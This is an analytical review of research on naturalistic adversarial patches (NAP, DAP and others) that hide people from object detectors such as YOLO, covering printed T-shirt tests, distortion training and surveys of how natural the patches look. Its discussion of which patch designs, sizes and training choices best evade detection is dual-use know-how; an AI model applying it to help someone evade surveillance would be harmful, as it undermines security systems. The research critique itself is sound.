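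*AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (Claudel, Guo and Xing, 2026) describes attacks on systems that match photographs of the same pedestrian from different cameras, a task closer to person detection. The paper describes a version with a GAN, but the natural-looking patches in its pipeline come from the latent space of a diffusion model. On the model used in training, mAP was 75% with a random patch, 5% with the natural-looking patch and 0.4% with the unrestricted patch. On an unseen model, the figures were 68%, 43% and 0.4%. Relative to the random patch, the natural-looking patch reduced mAP by 94% as much as the unrestricted patch did on the training model, but only 37% as much on the unseen one. Claudel and colleagues attribute this to the limited range of patches that the natural look allows.

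For hiding people from detectors, it is unclear which subject would be the equivalent of faces in face recognition. Detectors learn what a person looks like, but no particular picture indicates that a person is absent. One test would be to run NAP with generators trained on dogs, clothing and people, then compare the patches on unseen detectors to see whether a more closely related subject helps.

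## Printed patches on paper and clothing

The NAP scores above come from photographs with the patch added by software. A printed patch also has to work despite changes in its appearance caused by ink, fabric, lighting and the camera, often when seen from an awkward angle. Doan and colleagues' printed flower patches still fooled classifiers in more than 90% of video frames, but printed NAP patches have been much less reliable at hiding people from detectors.

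### What printing and filming change

Ink cannot reproduce every colour in an image file, so the printer substitutes nearby ones. Thys and colleagues added a non-printability score to their loss for this reason, but NAP's loss has no such term. The colours of fur and grass probably print more accurately than the saturated colours of a pixel-optimized patch, though Hu and colleagues did not measure this.

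The camera's software also changes the picture by adjusting colour and contrast before saving it. Wei and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks Against Person Detection* that ignoring this step makes the results of earlier attacks unstable and hard to reproduce. They tested their own patch on two cameras and four smartphones.

A printed patch loses detail as it gets farther from the camera. If a webcam records frames 1,280 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a patch 30 cm wide spans about 166 pixels from two metres away, and only 54 after the software shrinks the frame to the detector's 416 pixels. From nine metres, it spans about 12 pixels in the shrunken frame. BigGAN's patch starts out 128 pixels wide, so most of its detail is gone even at two metres.

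*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* describes the averaging of neighbouring pixels as colour mixing. This averaging turns fine black and white stripes grey but leaves a broad brown shape brown. Pictures of dogs are mostly broad shapes, which should help at a distance, but a NAP patch may also depend on finer texture.

A flat patch also looks narrower as it turns away from the camera, by 29% at 45 degrees and by half at 60 degrees. On clothing, folds hide parts of the patch, squeeze others together and cast shadows across it. *AdvReal* (2025) lists wrinkles, lighting and variation in people's poses and appearance among the reasons patches are less effective outside digital tests. Folds are also hard to simulate. According to *UV-Attack* (2025), basic transformations of a flat image do not capture how clothing distorts on a moving body.

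### Training on distorted patches

An attacker can prepare a patch for these changes with expectation over transformation (EOT), as Brown and colleagues did. In latent search, the software randomly distorts the generated patch before pasting it onto the image, and the loss function stays the same.

When the training copies include creases, the search has to find a compromise between patches that work well flat and patches that work well creased. Suppose one dog picture lowers the detector's score to 0.1 when flat and 0.8 when creased, while another lowers it to 0.3 and 0.4. Training only on flat copies favours the first. If half of the copies are creased, the average scores are 0.45 and 0.35, so training favours the second, although it is weaker when flat.

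Hu and colleagues tried six distortions: rotating the patch within the image, turning it sideways, shifting it, covering part of it, creasing it and blurring it. Some evidence from other attacks suggests that training with such distortions helps in real scenes. In *AdvScene*'s tests, expectation over transformation (EOT) with realistic geometry widened the range of views from which a patch worked, while the non-printability score and total variation mainly affected how printable or smooth the patch was.

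### The T-shirt test

For their main physical test, Hu and colleagues printed a NAP dog, 30 × 40 cm, on a T-shirt. The wearer stood next to someone in an ordinary shirt, about two metres from the camera, and both moved one step back and forth and from side to side. The detector was YOLOv4tiny, which Hu and colleagues had also used to make the patch. It found the wearer in every setting when they had no patch. With the patch, detection recall was:

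| Setting | Detection recall |
|---|---|
| Lab | 23.80% |
| Living room | 24.49% |
| Hallway | 38.46% |
| Balcony | 44.33% |
| Grass field | 43.14% |

The text of the paper gives recall as about 23.80% indoors and 43.14% outdoors, which are the best results in each group; the averages are 28.9% and 43.7%. However, the main paper indicates that this patch was trained without random distortions, so a patch trained for clothing might do better.

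The *Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* give further, less favourable results. The numbers in brackets are the detector's average confidence.

| Movement | Recall indoors | Recall outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 1.00 (0.896) | 1.00 (0.892) |
| Facing front | 0.389 (0.467) | 0.505 (0.501) |
| Small steps | 0.421 (0.504) | 0.551 (0.535) |
| Body rotation | 0.482 (0.513) | 0.824 (0.631) |

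Outdoors, the detector found the wearer more than 80% of the time when they turned, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the patch is sensitive to rotation. Small steps were the closest match to the movements in the main test, but recall was still higher than in any of that test's corresponding settings. They do not say whether both tests used the same patch, but the difference of about 11 points outdoors shows how much results can change between recordings.

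The confidence scores with the patch are also close to the detection threshold of 0.5. Indoors, the patch lowered the average score from 0.896 to 0.467 when the wearer faced the camera. An operator who set the threshold at 0.4 would probably detect the wearer in many more frames but also get more false alarms.

Even the best-performing patch would not hide its wearer from a system that raises an alarm whenever it detects a person. At 30 frames per second, a recall of 23.8% means about seven detections per second on average. The gaps between detections could be longer if the misses came in runs, for instance while the wearer stood still. Hu and colleagues report only the overall share of detections, so the length of these gaps is unknown.

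A test with one wearer, one printed shirt and one detector can show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work. Hundreds of frames from one video provide less evidence than hundreds of independent tests because neighbouring frames show nearly the same pose, light and folds. The shirt could hang differently on another wearer, and an attacker who doesn't know the detector would also need a patch developed on other detectors to work on this one.

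The second person in the video helped check that the detector worked in that scene, but did not control for the print. A better control would be the same T-shirt with an ordinary picture of a dog. In an aerial setting, *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) found that much of the attack success researchers commonly report comes from adding any object of similar size. A T-shirt print seen from two metres may have a smaller effect of this kind, but Hu and colleagues did not measure it.

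### What each distortion costs

Hu and colleagues tested the six distortions more systematically in digital photographs. The table gives YOLOv4tiny's mAP in percent under each distortion. The single-patch results are from the main paper, and the averages over three starting codes are from the supplement.

| Distortion in the test | One patch, trained without it | One patch, trained with it | Average of three, trained without it | Average of three, trained with it |
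|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation within the image | 13.42 | 10.16 | 19.16 | 17.46 |
| Turning sideways | 26.25 | 27.77 | 32.50 | 30.75 |
| Shift in position | 30.15 | 31.63 | 34.75 | 34.48 |
| Partial covering | 34.92 | 37.25 | 38.57 | 30.51 |
| Creases | 12.77 | 15.03 | 17.22 | 17.83 |
| Blur | 12.92 | 15.07 | 19.95 | 18.04 |
| All six | 63.37 | 60.44 | Not reported | Not reported |

The single patch left 8.67% without any distortion. Creases, blur and rotation within the image each added less than 5 points, while covering part of the patch added 26. Shifting the patch added 21 points even though the picture stayed the same, so a T-shirt riding up or twisting could matter more than a few wrinkles.

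Averaged over three patches each, training on separate distortions helped with every distortion except creases. Most of the gains were under 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance with so few patches. Only the gain for partial covering, 8 points, was much larger. The single patches discussed earlier make this training look nearly useless, but the one trained without distortions came from an unusually good starting code.

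With all six distortions together, training lowered the mAP from 63.37% to 60.44%. The comparison used only one patch of each kind, and the difference is smaller than the usual variation between starting codes. Both scores are also close to the 64.74% that this detector scored with a plain grey patch and no distortions. A grey patch would probably lower the mAP less if it were shifted or partly covered, so the NAP patches may still have had some effect, but Hu and colleagues did not test a grey patch with the distortions.

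Their suggestion that the latent space may be too limited is based on this result. Each added distortion rules out some dog pictures that would otherwise work, and the generator may be unable to produce any that meet all the requirements.

But perhaps no patch of this size could stay effective under all six distortions. A pixel-optimized patch also becomes less effective if an object covers the part that matters or the patch slides off the middle of the body. Training one on the same distortions would help to settle this. If it also left about 60%, the generator would not be the main obstacle.

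### Testing the latent-space explanation

*DAP*, by Guesmi and colleagues, takes up this explanation as an argument for abandoning GANs. In the version published at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2024, the group trained NAP-style patches with more and more distortions at different latent limits. The supplement gives these mAP scores for YOLOv3:

| Distortions in training | $\tau=1$ | $\tau=50$ | $\tau=100$ |
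|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.81% | 47.57% | 49.67% |
| Noise | 52.55% | 48.51% | 49.60% |
| Noise and rotation | 54.05% | 50.44% | 49.99% |
| Noise, rotation and creases | 55.16% | 52.07% | 51.76% |

The group concludes that the attack weakens as distortions accumulate because the latent space is too limited. The weakening fits the table, where the mAP rises by 2 to 5 points between the top and bottom rows, but the explanation does not follow. If the latent space were too limited, distortions should weaken the attack most at the tightest limit and least at the loosest. The increases show no such pattern. They are 2.35 points at $\tau=1$, 4.50 at $\tau=50$ and 2.09 at $\tau=100$, all about as small as the variation between starting codes.

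In a similar test on YOLOv3tiny in the main paper, adding noise, rotation and creases raised the mAP from 23.43% to 29.82% at $\tau=1$, and from 13.21% to 21.53% at $\tau=100$. The looser limit, $\tau=100$, gave stronger patches with and without distortions, but the distortions weakened those patches more, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

Changing $\tau$ also tests only one meaning of "too limited", because a looser limit lets the latent code move further but leaves it with 120 numbers. StyleGAN usually has a 512-number code, so the StyleGAN patches trained against YOLOv3 in *DAP* give some evidence about whether more numbers help. Distortions raised the mAP from 44.42% to 47.88% at $\tau=50$ and from 44.87% to 49.14% at $\tau=100$, so they weakened these patches about as much as the BigGAN ones. If this generator had the usual code length, the extra numbers did not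 obviously help.

### How DAP works without a generator

DAP (dynamic adversarial patch) starts from random pixels and changes them directly. To keep the result natural, the attacker chooses an ordinary picture $N$, such as a dog, and rewards the patch $P$ for resembling it:

$$L_{total}=L_{det}+4L_{sim}+0.5L_{tv},\qquad L_{sim}=-\left(\frac{P\cdot N}{\lVert P\rVert\,\lVert N\rVert}\right)^2.$$

$L_{det}$ is the product of objectness and person score, averaged over the detections in each photograph and then over the photographs. $L_{tv}$ is the total variation. The fraction in $L_{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of the two pictures, treated as lists of pixel values, and equals 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other.

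Cosine similarity is a loose measure of resemblance. Suppose the pixel values of $N$ have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. A blank grey patch would then have a cosine similarity of about 0.89 with it, giving an $L_{sim}$ of −0.8. The lowest possible value is −1, so only the remaining 0.2 rewards the patch for showing a dog. The weight of 4 raises that to 0.8, roughly the size of the detection loss, so resemblance and attack strength still have fairly equal influence on the patch.

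Guesmi's group squared the cosine to slow the similarity loss, which was falling much faster than the detection loss. But for a cosine $c$, the slope of $c^2$ is $2c$, which is greater than the slope of $c$, which is 1, whenever $c>0.5$. With the picture above, even random noise starts at a cosine of about 0.77, so squaring would strengthen the pull towards the picture from the beginning.

The choice of picture limits how well the attack works, much as the choice of a generator's subject does. The dog patch reduced YOLOv3tiny's mAP to 6.54%, the bicycle patch to 18.43% and the cat patch to 42.67%. Without the similarity loss, the patch turned into conspicuous noise and reduced mAP to 2.54%. Keeping the patch natural-looking therefore left mAP about 4 points higher for the dog and about 40 points higher for the cat.

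### The simulated creases

During training, DAP rotates the patch by up to 20 degrees and varies its perspective, size, brightness, contrast and noise. It then adds creases. For each one, the software picks a random point on the patch and a displacement vector. Pixels on the line through that point, in the direction of the vector, move by the full length of the vector. Other pixels move in the same direction by a fraction of it:

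$$m=1-\frac{d^2}{w^2+h^2},$$

where $d$ is the pixel's distance from the line, and $w$ and $h$ are the width and height of the patch. (The paper writes $d^2$ with an angle, but the result is the same.)

On a 100 × 100 patch with a crease through the middle, a pixel 50 pixels from the line has $m=1-2{,}500/20{,}000=0.875$. If the pixels on the line move by 10 pixels, this one moves by 8.75, so most of the movement shifts the whole patch and only 1.25 pixels of it is bending. The pixels move parallel to the line, so the formula doesn't squeeze any of the picture together, although the group describes the transformation as compressing the pixels. The formula also doesn't reproduce the way a real fold can hide part of a shirt and cast a shadow.

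### Digital comparisons of NAP and DAP

The next table compares the two attacks on INRIA photographs. The distorted patches have simulated deformations, including creases. The scores for NAP's flat patches come from Hu and colleagues, except the one for YOLOv7, which they did not test.

| Detector | NAP, flat | DAP, flat | NAP, distorted | DAP, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 12.06% | 19.51% | Not reported | Not reported |
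| YOLOv3 | 34.93% | 32.63% | 77.37% | 37.70% |
| YOLOv3tiny | 10.02% | 6.54% | 69.20% | 15.44% |
| YOLOv4 | 22.63% | 24.65% | Not reported | Not reported |
| YOLOv4tiny | 8.67% | 16.98% | Not reported | Not reported |
| YOLOv7 | 60.78% | 17.72% | 72.46% | 36.67% |
| Faster R-CNN | 42.47% | 19.19% | 75.1% | 30.60% |

With flat patches, neither attack is consistently better. NAP lowers mAP more on YOLOv2, YOLOv4 and YOLOv4tiny, and DAP lowers it more on the other four detectors. DAP's largest lead with flat patches is on YOLOv7, but *DAP* doesn't make clear whether the group retrained NAP for that comparison.

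When the patches are distorted, DAP wins every comparison by a wide margin. On YOLOv3tiny, distortion raises the detector's mAP against the NAP patch from 10.02% to 69.20%. Hu and colleagues measured a slightly lower mAP, 67.52%, for a flat grey patch, so the distorted NAP patch did little more than cover part of the person.

Creases alone probably did not cause this collapse. In Hu and colleagues' tests, simulated creases raised NAP's mAP by only about 4 points on YOLOv4tiny. The two papers simulate creases differently, but the caption in *DAP* describes the distortions as "rigid and non-rigid", which suggests rotations and similar changes were included. The 69.20% is closer to what Hu and colleagues found with all six distortions at once.

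The comparison is also uneven because DAP was trained for distortions and NAP was not. The group's own test of latent limits is fairer, since it used GAN patches trained with noise, rotation and creases. These left YOLOv3tiny at 21.53% with $\tau=100$ and 29.82% with $\tau=1$. The paper doesn't specify whether the test patches were distorted. If they were, training removes most of NAP's weakness. DAP's lead would shrink from 54 points to 6 at $\tau=100$, where the group found NAP's patches unrealistic, or to 14 at $\tau=1$, where they looked more natural.

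Patch size also complicates DAP's scores. The paper's size test on YOLOv3tiny lists 6.54% at scale 0.6 and 15.44% at scale 0.5. The same two scores appear in the comparison with NAP, but for flat and distorted patches respectively, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. According to the paper, DAP's scale of 0.5 corresponds to NAP's usual scale of 0.2. If the size test is labeled correctly, the flat DAP patch in the comparison was larger than NAP's, and at equal size DAP would leave 15.44% against NAP's 10.02%.

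### Printed NAP and DAP patches

For a test on paper, Guesmi's group took pictures of a person holding a printed patch at different distances and angles and in different lighting. They report 100 test samples. To add creases, they crumpled the paper. The supplement to *DAP* gives these attack success rates:

| Detector and paper | NAP | DAP |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3tiny, smooth paper | 30% | 75% |
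| YOLOv3tiny, crumpled paper | 20% | 65% |
| YOLOv7 | 18% | 52% |

If each patch had about 100 pictures, a 45-point gap is too large to come from chance differences between the pictures. It could still partly reflect the choice of which NAP patch to print, since NAP's results vary so much with the starting code.

Crumpling the paper weakened each attack by 10 points, so DAP's lead was the same with and without creases. Training on creases therefore can't explain the lead alone. DAP's training also covered rotation, perspective, brightness and size, which all vary when someone holds up smooth paper. This broader training is a more likely reason for the lead, and an attacker could use it for NAP too.

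The recall figures in the text are not all consistent with the table. A success rate of 65% on crumpled paper implies a recall of 35%, meaning the detector still found the person 35% of the time. One sentence gives that figure, but another cites the same table for a recall of 45% with creases and rotations. DAP would remain far ahead of NAP with either figure.

The group also printed both patches on T-shirts and filmed a wearer about three metres from the camera. The prints measured 20.5 × 21.5 cm, just over a third the area of the one Hu and colleagues used. The wearer moved around and deliberately wrinkled the shirt. He sometimes covered the patch with his hand to provide a baseline for YOLOv3tiny.

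The results need some interpretation. *DAP* reports a "true positive rate" of 92.01% for DAP and 57.22% for NAP, and explains it as the share of missed detections that the patch caused. By the formulas in the supplement, the true positive and false negative rates should add up to 100%, but for DAP they add up to 132%. The published rates do add up if they describe frames with the patch visible and frames with it hidden separately:

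| Patch | Wearer missed, patch visible | Wearer missed, patch hidden |
|---|---|---|
| DAP | 92.01% | 40.33% |
| NAP | 57.22% | 56.67% |

On this reading, NAP's patch made practically no difference, while DAP's raised the share of missed detections by 52 percentage points. The detector missed the wearer in about half of the frames without a patch, so a large part of either attack's apparent success would have occurred without a patch. By contrast, in the tests by Hu and colleagues, YOLOv4tiny detected the unpatched wearer in every setting.

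These results look much worse for NAP than the original T-shirt test, but the print was smaller, the camera was further away and the wrinkles were deliberate. The print would have covered only about a sixth as much of the video frame as the original did. Both attacks were tested under the same conditions, so they can still be compared. DAP is the better choice for a small print on a moving shirt, but a large NAP print may still work at two metres.

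### Later tests at measured distances and angles

Papers on competing attacks often describe patches like NAP's as fragile. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) lists limited robustness to viewpoint and clothing deformation among the weaknesses of patch attacks, including generator-based ones, and promotes patterns that cover whole garments. But physical comparisons often leave NAP out. *AdvReal* reports an average success rate of 70.13% against YOLOv12 in physical tests, but its main comparison is with two other attacks, which reached 21.65% and 19.70%.

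*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* includes NAP in a later physical test. A person wore an A4 print on the chest while the distance to the camera shrank from 20 metres to zero. The results for NAP, 5 and 0.17, apparently mean that the patch hid the wearer for five frames, or 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second.

If so, NAP failed almost completely, although the test was demanding. An A4 sheet has about half the area of the original T-shirt print, and at 20 metres it would be only a few pixels wide in the detector's 416-pixel input. The paper also proposes a strict measure of success, under which a person counts as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps them.

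Other tests measure the effect of distance on different patches. Zheng and colleagues recorded 540 frames of a printed patch with a phone, and the detector's AP rose from 60% to 85% as the distance increased from 0 to 9 metres. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports 20 trials of a 24 × 24 cm print at each combination of distance (0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres) and angle (facing the camera or turned 30 degrees to either side). The patch worked better at 1 to 1.5 metres than at 0.5 metres, and best when facing the camera. The paper includes NAP only in its digital comparison. All the distances in these tests are short for a surveillance camera.

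*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* reports the most carefully controlled of these tests. It used life-sized cardboard figures instead of people and displayed the patches on a screen instead of paper, so the researchers could show different patches in exactly the same place and light. They tested distances from 2 to 9 metres and angles of up to 45 degrees sideways and 20 degrees vertically, with a black screen and random noise as controls.

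The researchers tested the Thys patch and their own patches, which have larger areas of uniform colour. All of the patches tended to weaken with distance, but the results varied widely between neighbouring positions. The detector was also less confident about distant figures when there was no attack, so a missed detection from nine metres is weak evidence that a patch works unless there is a control. The researchers' own patches did better than the Thys patch at most distances and angles, which supports the idea that coarse shapes survive filming better than fine detail.

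The researchers used the same set-up to test the patches on detectors that had not been used to make them, but the results "were not good enough to be reported". This is discouraging for NAP, because its patches already transferred worse than the Thys patch in digital tests. The same set-up would suit a comparison of a NAP patch with an ordinary picture of a dog, although a flat screen cannot reproduce ink or folds.

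Simulations can greatly overestimate how well a patch works at steep angles. *AdvScene* compared simulated and real views of the same patches in seven scenes. Pasting a transformed patch into a flat image predicted success rates fairly well overall, with 93.54% agreement. But for cameras less than a metre away and more than 45 degrees to the side, the simulation predicted success in 59.85% of views, while the real patches succeeded in 0.19%. The simulated patch can stay clearly visible at angles where a real one is strongly foreshortened or partly out of sight. *AdvScene* tested neither NAP nor clothing, but NAP's digital scores under rotation also come from transforming a flat picture, so they may overstate its performance at steep angles.

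## Whether people find the patches natural

A "natural" patch can mean one that resembles a real photograph, one that fits the place where people see it, or one that nobody suspects of being an attack. An anime face from StyleGAN2 would not pass for a photograph, but it would look ordinary on a T-shirt. A photograph of a flower would look odd on a stop sign, though a driver who noticed it might blame a prank rather than an attack on a car's camera. Wang and colleagues link naturalness to how suspicious an object seems to people, but the surveys of patches made by latent search mostly measure resemblance to a photograph.

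### Surveys of NAP, TnT and BBNP

Hu and colleagues ran two surveys, each with 24 people, who voted for every picture that looked natural. One survey mixed three NAP patches with 12 pixel-optimized patches from two earlier attacks. In the paper's table, two NAP patches got votes from 66.7% and 75% of participants, a patch by Thys and colleagues got votes from 8.3%, and a patch from the other earlier attack got votes from 50%. The other survey mixed six NAP patches with six real pictures. In the table, 62.5% of participants voted for a NAP patch and 100% voted for a photograph of a dog.

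With so few voters, some of these gaps could be due to chance. The NAP patch, at 66.7%, beat the pixel-optimized patch, at 50%, by only four votes. Even if only those four people judged the two pictures differently, random choices would produce such a one-sided split one time in eight. The gap between the real dog and the NAP patch is more reliable. Nine people voted for the photograph but not the patch, and nobody did the reverse, which would happen by chance about one time in 256. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and expect better generators to close it.

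Doan and colleagues copied this procedure for their TnT flowers but recruited 250 people for each survey. One survey showed three TnT flowers, three patches by Brown and colleagues and three noisy LaVAN patches. TnT scored 90.0%, the Brown patches 12.0% and LaVAN 0.4%. The other survey mixed three TnT flowers with three pictures of real flowers from Google Images. TnT scored 89.6% and the real flowers 97.2%.

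The paper prints one score per method, although each method contributed three pictures. Each score is probably the vote for a single picture, not an average over three. All five scores are whole numbers of people out of 250. Averages over three pictures would be totals out of 750, and all five would match whole numbers out of 250 only about once in 243 times. If each score is for one picture, the paper leaves out the votes for the other two flowers in each survey. The difference between the real and generated flowers is then 19 people, which is too many for chance, but it compares only one flower of each kind.

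For *Patch of Invisibility*, 40 people rated nine patches from 1 to 7. Unlike participants in the other surveys, they received a definition of naturalness, which was essentially "how authentic the image appears". The researchers averaged the ratings for each patch and converted the averages to a scale from 0 to 100%.

| Attack | Scores of the three patches | Published average |
|---|---|---|
| BBNP | 58%, 74%, 85% | 72.3% |
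| NAP | 54%, 100%, 25% | 59.6% |
| Thys and colleagues | 30%, 12%, 0% | 14.6% |

(The three scores in the last row actually average 14.0%.)

The scores of exactly 0% and 100% suggest that the researchers rescaled the ratings so that the lowest-rated patch got 0% and the highest-rated got 100%. Otherwise, all 40 people would have had to give one patch a 1 and another a 7. On a rescaled range, BBNP's 72.3% shows only how it rated relative to the other eight patches. If the average ratings ran from 2 to 5, BBNP would have averaged about 4.2 out of 7 and NAP about 3.8. The survey included no real photographs, so it doesn't show how high an ordinary picture would score.

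### The spread between NAP patches

The researchers conclude that BBNP patches look more natural than NAP patches, but the individual scores only weakly support this. NAP produced the highest-rated patch in the survey, but also one that scored below a patch by Thys and colleagues. NAP's three scores have a standard deviation of about 38 points, so the 12.7-point difference between the averages is only about half its standard error. A different set of three NAP patches could easily have reversed the order.

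Recruiting more people would not solve this problem. Forty raters can score one picture fairly precisely, but they can't show what the next run of NAP will produce. To estimate that, the researchers would need many patches from each attack, made with different starting codes and including any that look bad. NAP sometimes fails to produce realistic pictures, as *DAP* also reports, so leaving out the failures could raise its average score considerably.

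An attacker who keeps only the best patch cares more about its naturalness score of 100% than the average of 59.6%. But that patch must also hide people from the detector, and the survey doesn't pair each patch's naturalness score with a detection score. Looking natural and hiding people may conflict, as they did in the ten-person ranking by Hu and colleagues. A more useful figure would be the share of runs that produce a patch above a chosen level on both measures.

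### From "natural" to "unsuspected"

All three groups chose the pictures for their own surveys and showed them to participants in isolation. The supplement by Hu and colleagues shows sets of pictures with no shirts or people in them. Participants looking closely at a picture can find a misshapen ear that would be invisible on a shirt several metres away, but they can't tell from an isolated picture whether a large rectangular picture of a dog would look strange on a particular shirt.

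The voters also faced no consequences for missing an attack or raising a false alarm, whereas a guard would face consequences for both. If a guard saw 1,000 ordinary picture T-shirts for every adversarial one, and stopped 1% of the ordinary shirts and 37.5% of the adversarial ones (the share of people who did not vote for the NAP patch in the comparison with real pictures), the guard would stop about 27 innocent people for every attacker caught. The guard might soon give up stopping anyone, so a patch that many people find unnatural could still get past.

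Papers often don't test this with people. *Patch of Invisibility* describes BBNP patches as more natural "and thus harder to detect and identify". Chen and colleagues ran two surveys of 30 people each, asking for scores out of 100 in a comparison that included NAP. Their own patches scored higher, so they inferred that people would be less likely to judge these patches malicious. Guesmi and colleagues surveyed 20 people for *AdvART*, asking for a single score covering both naturalness and the absence of conspicuous patterns. A colourful but realistic parrot could rate well for naturalness and badly for conspicuousness, so a single score doesn't show which quality a participant was judging.

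Even the word "natural" can be understood in different ways. Half of the voters in the first survey by Hu and colleagues accepted a pixel-optimized patch as natural, perhaps because it resembled a scene or just a pleasant print. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) warns that people asked about naturalness without guidance may judge photographic beauty instead of physical plausibility. In its experiments on altered faces, shadows and reflections, participants first saw examples and learned which feature to judge. The definition in *Patch of Invisibility* also gives some guidance, but it directs people to judge whether a patch looks realistic, not whether it looks suspicious.

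### How the setting changes the answer

In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a picture's naturalness depends on where it appears. They split 28 people into two groups. One group compared ten pictures in pairs and chose the more natural one. The other chose the picture that would be more natural to attach to a car. The first group favoured a flower, a bird and a cat, while the second favoured a cat, a dog and the cartoon character Pikachu.

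The flower ranked first when people judged it alone but fell out of the top three for the car, so TnT's 90% may not carry over to a traffic sign. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that flowers may not look "in-place" in every scene and suggest choosing another subject to suit the setting. In interviews with Li's group, participants said they paid more attention to a picture's meaning when they thought about the car and to its structure when they judged it alone. However, the car group saw the picture and the car separately and had to imagine the combination.

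*Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023) reports a more realistic comparison, in which participants rated how natural eight patterns looked on the same computer-generated T-shirt, from 1 to 7. Two ordinary textures scored 6.08 and 5.05. An adversarial camouflage pattern scored 4.89, significantly higher than the other five adversarial patterns. People are used to seeing camouflage on clothes, even though it looks nothing like a photograph of a real scene. This suggests that a patch for a T-shirt can look ordinary without an image prior learned from photographs.

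### The Physical Attack Naturalness dataset

Li and colleagues also collected the largest set of ratings, the Physical Attack Naturalness (PAN) dataset. Its 2,688 images show a car in a driving simulator, either plain, painted with ordinary pictures, or covered by one of five adversarial patterns. Each of these seven versions appears in 384 images, which vary in background, lighting, distance and viewing angle.

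The raters were 126 people recruited on a university campus, each assigned 320 pictures. They looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, then rated it from 1 ("bad") to 5 ("excellent") on a dark screen. They were asked to judge whether the picture was "natural and beautiful" in a physical setting, so the scores reflect taste as well as naturalness.

Individual raters often disagreed. Li and colleagues removed three people who had given the same score more than 80% of the time, then removed the ratings that agreed least with the rest. This raised a measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, from 0.22 to 0.34. Removing dissenting ratings is bound to raise agreement, so 0.22 may better reflect how much people differ. Averaging reduces the effect of this disagreement. If the measure describes single ratings, the average of ten has a reliability of about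 0.74 before the removals and 0.84 after.

The plain car averaged 3.93, and the most natural-looking attack averaged 2.77. Part of that gap may come from having any picture on the car, so the painted cars are a better control. Three of the attacks constrain their pattern to resemble a chosen image, much as a patch attacker might choose a dog. Changing that image to a cat, the most natural-looking choice, raised their scores by 5% to 8%, or at most about 0.2 points. Changing the viewing conditions could raise a score by up to 34.73%. Cars looked more natural from farther away and in brighter light, but the background made no significant difference. People also gave lower ratings when they kept their gaze on the car or concentrated it in one place.

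UPC looked more natural than AdvCam overall, but AdvCam looked more natural from some angles and at ten metres. A survey that shows each patch from only one viewpoint can therefore favour one attack, accidentally or deliberately.

Attacks also scored much better for naturalness in their own papers than in the PAN dataset. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), which introduced AdvCam, 130 people called AdvCam's pictures "natural and realistic" 80.7% of the time. In *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (2021), 106 people rated several car patterns, and the paper's own attack scored 60.4% for naturalness against 43.4% for MeshAdv. In the PAN dataset, MeshAdv came first among the five attacks, ahead of both AdvCam and the Dual Attention attack. Li's group regenerated the patterns and used different scenes and instructions, so this doesn't prove that the earlier surveys were wrong, but it does show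 that an attack with a high score in its own paper may score lower in a different survey.

The dataset includes no patches made by latent search, so there is no PAN score for NAP, BBNP or TnT. Its results for cars may not apply to T-shirts, because people expect to see pictures on T-shirts.

Software is not yet a good substitute for human raters. SSIM, a common measure of image similarity, had a rank correlation of only 0.46 with the PAN ratings, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A network that Li's group trained on the ratings reached 0.75, but only 0.43 on photographs of a toy car with printed patterns. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which attacks robots with patches from a diffusion model, crops each patch with its surroundings and measures features such as the colour change at the patch's edge. However, a smooth edge doesn't guarantee that a person would overlook the patch.

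### Recent tests of noticing

Some newer studies come closer to measuring suspicion. For *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning saw pairs of images, one clean and one attacked. They could pick the attacked image or answer that both looked clean or both looked adversarial. They identified 4.2% of the attacked images made with the paper's method and 94.5% of those made with a noisier one. People with a faint suspicion could still answer that both looked clean, so 4.2% probably understates what they could detect if they had to pick one. The patches are also nearly invisible, unlike a dog on a T-shirt, and the participants knew to look for attacks.

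*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an attack that makes a car's software detect a traffic sign where a person sees none. In its study, 121 people judged whether a picture contained a real sign and, separately, how stealthy the attack was. The paper attributes its good stealthiness results to elements such as pandas, which make the fake signs resemble everyday artwork. Scratches and fading are more usual on a road sign than a flower is, and in *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), 32 people rated signs with this kind of simulated damage as almost as natural as real signs.

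Three other recent papers assume an answer without testing whether passers-by notice a NAP shirt. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* treats patches as a good disguise because posters, papers and phones "readily blend into everyday surroundings". *Distillation-Enhanced Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2025) argues instead that natural-looking patterns such as dogs still lack "true stealthiness". *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) describes hypothetical onlookers remarking on a strange T-shirt or an odd logo, and proposes keeping a familiar logo or cartoon character while changing its background or pose.

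Such a test would not be difficult. Participants could watch footage of a doorway while doing a guard's work, such as checking badges. Different groups would see the same person in a NAP shirt, a shirt with the Thys patch, a shirt with a real photograph of a dog, or a plain shirt. The researchers would then ask whether anything had seemed unusual, without first mentioning attacks. Other participants would know about adversarial patches from the start, and would earn money for each attacker they stopped and lose money for each innocent visitor they stopped. If they stopped people in the NAP shirt no more often than people in the shirt with the dog photograph, the disguise would have worked, even if everyone could tell the two pictures apart up close.
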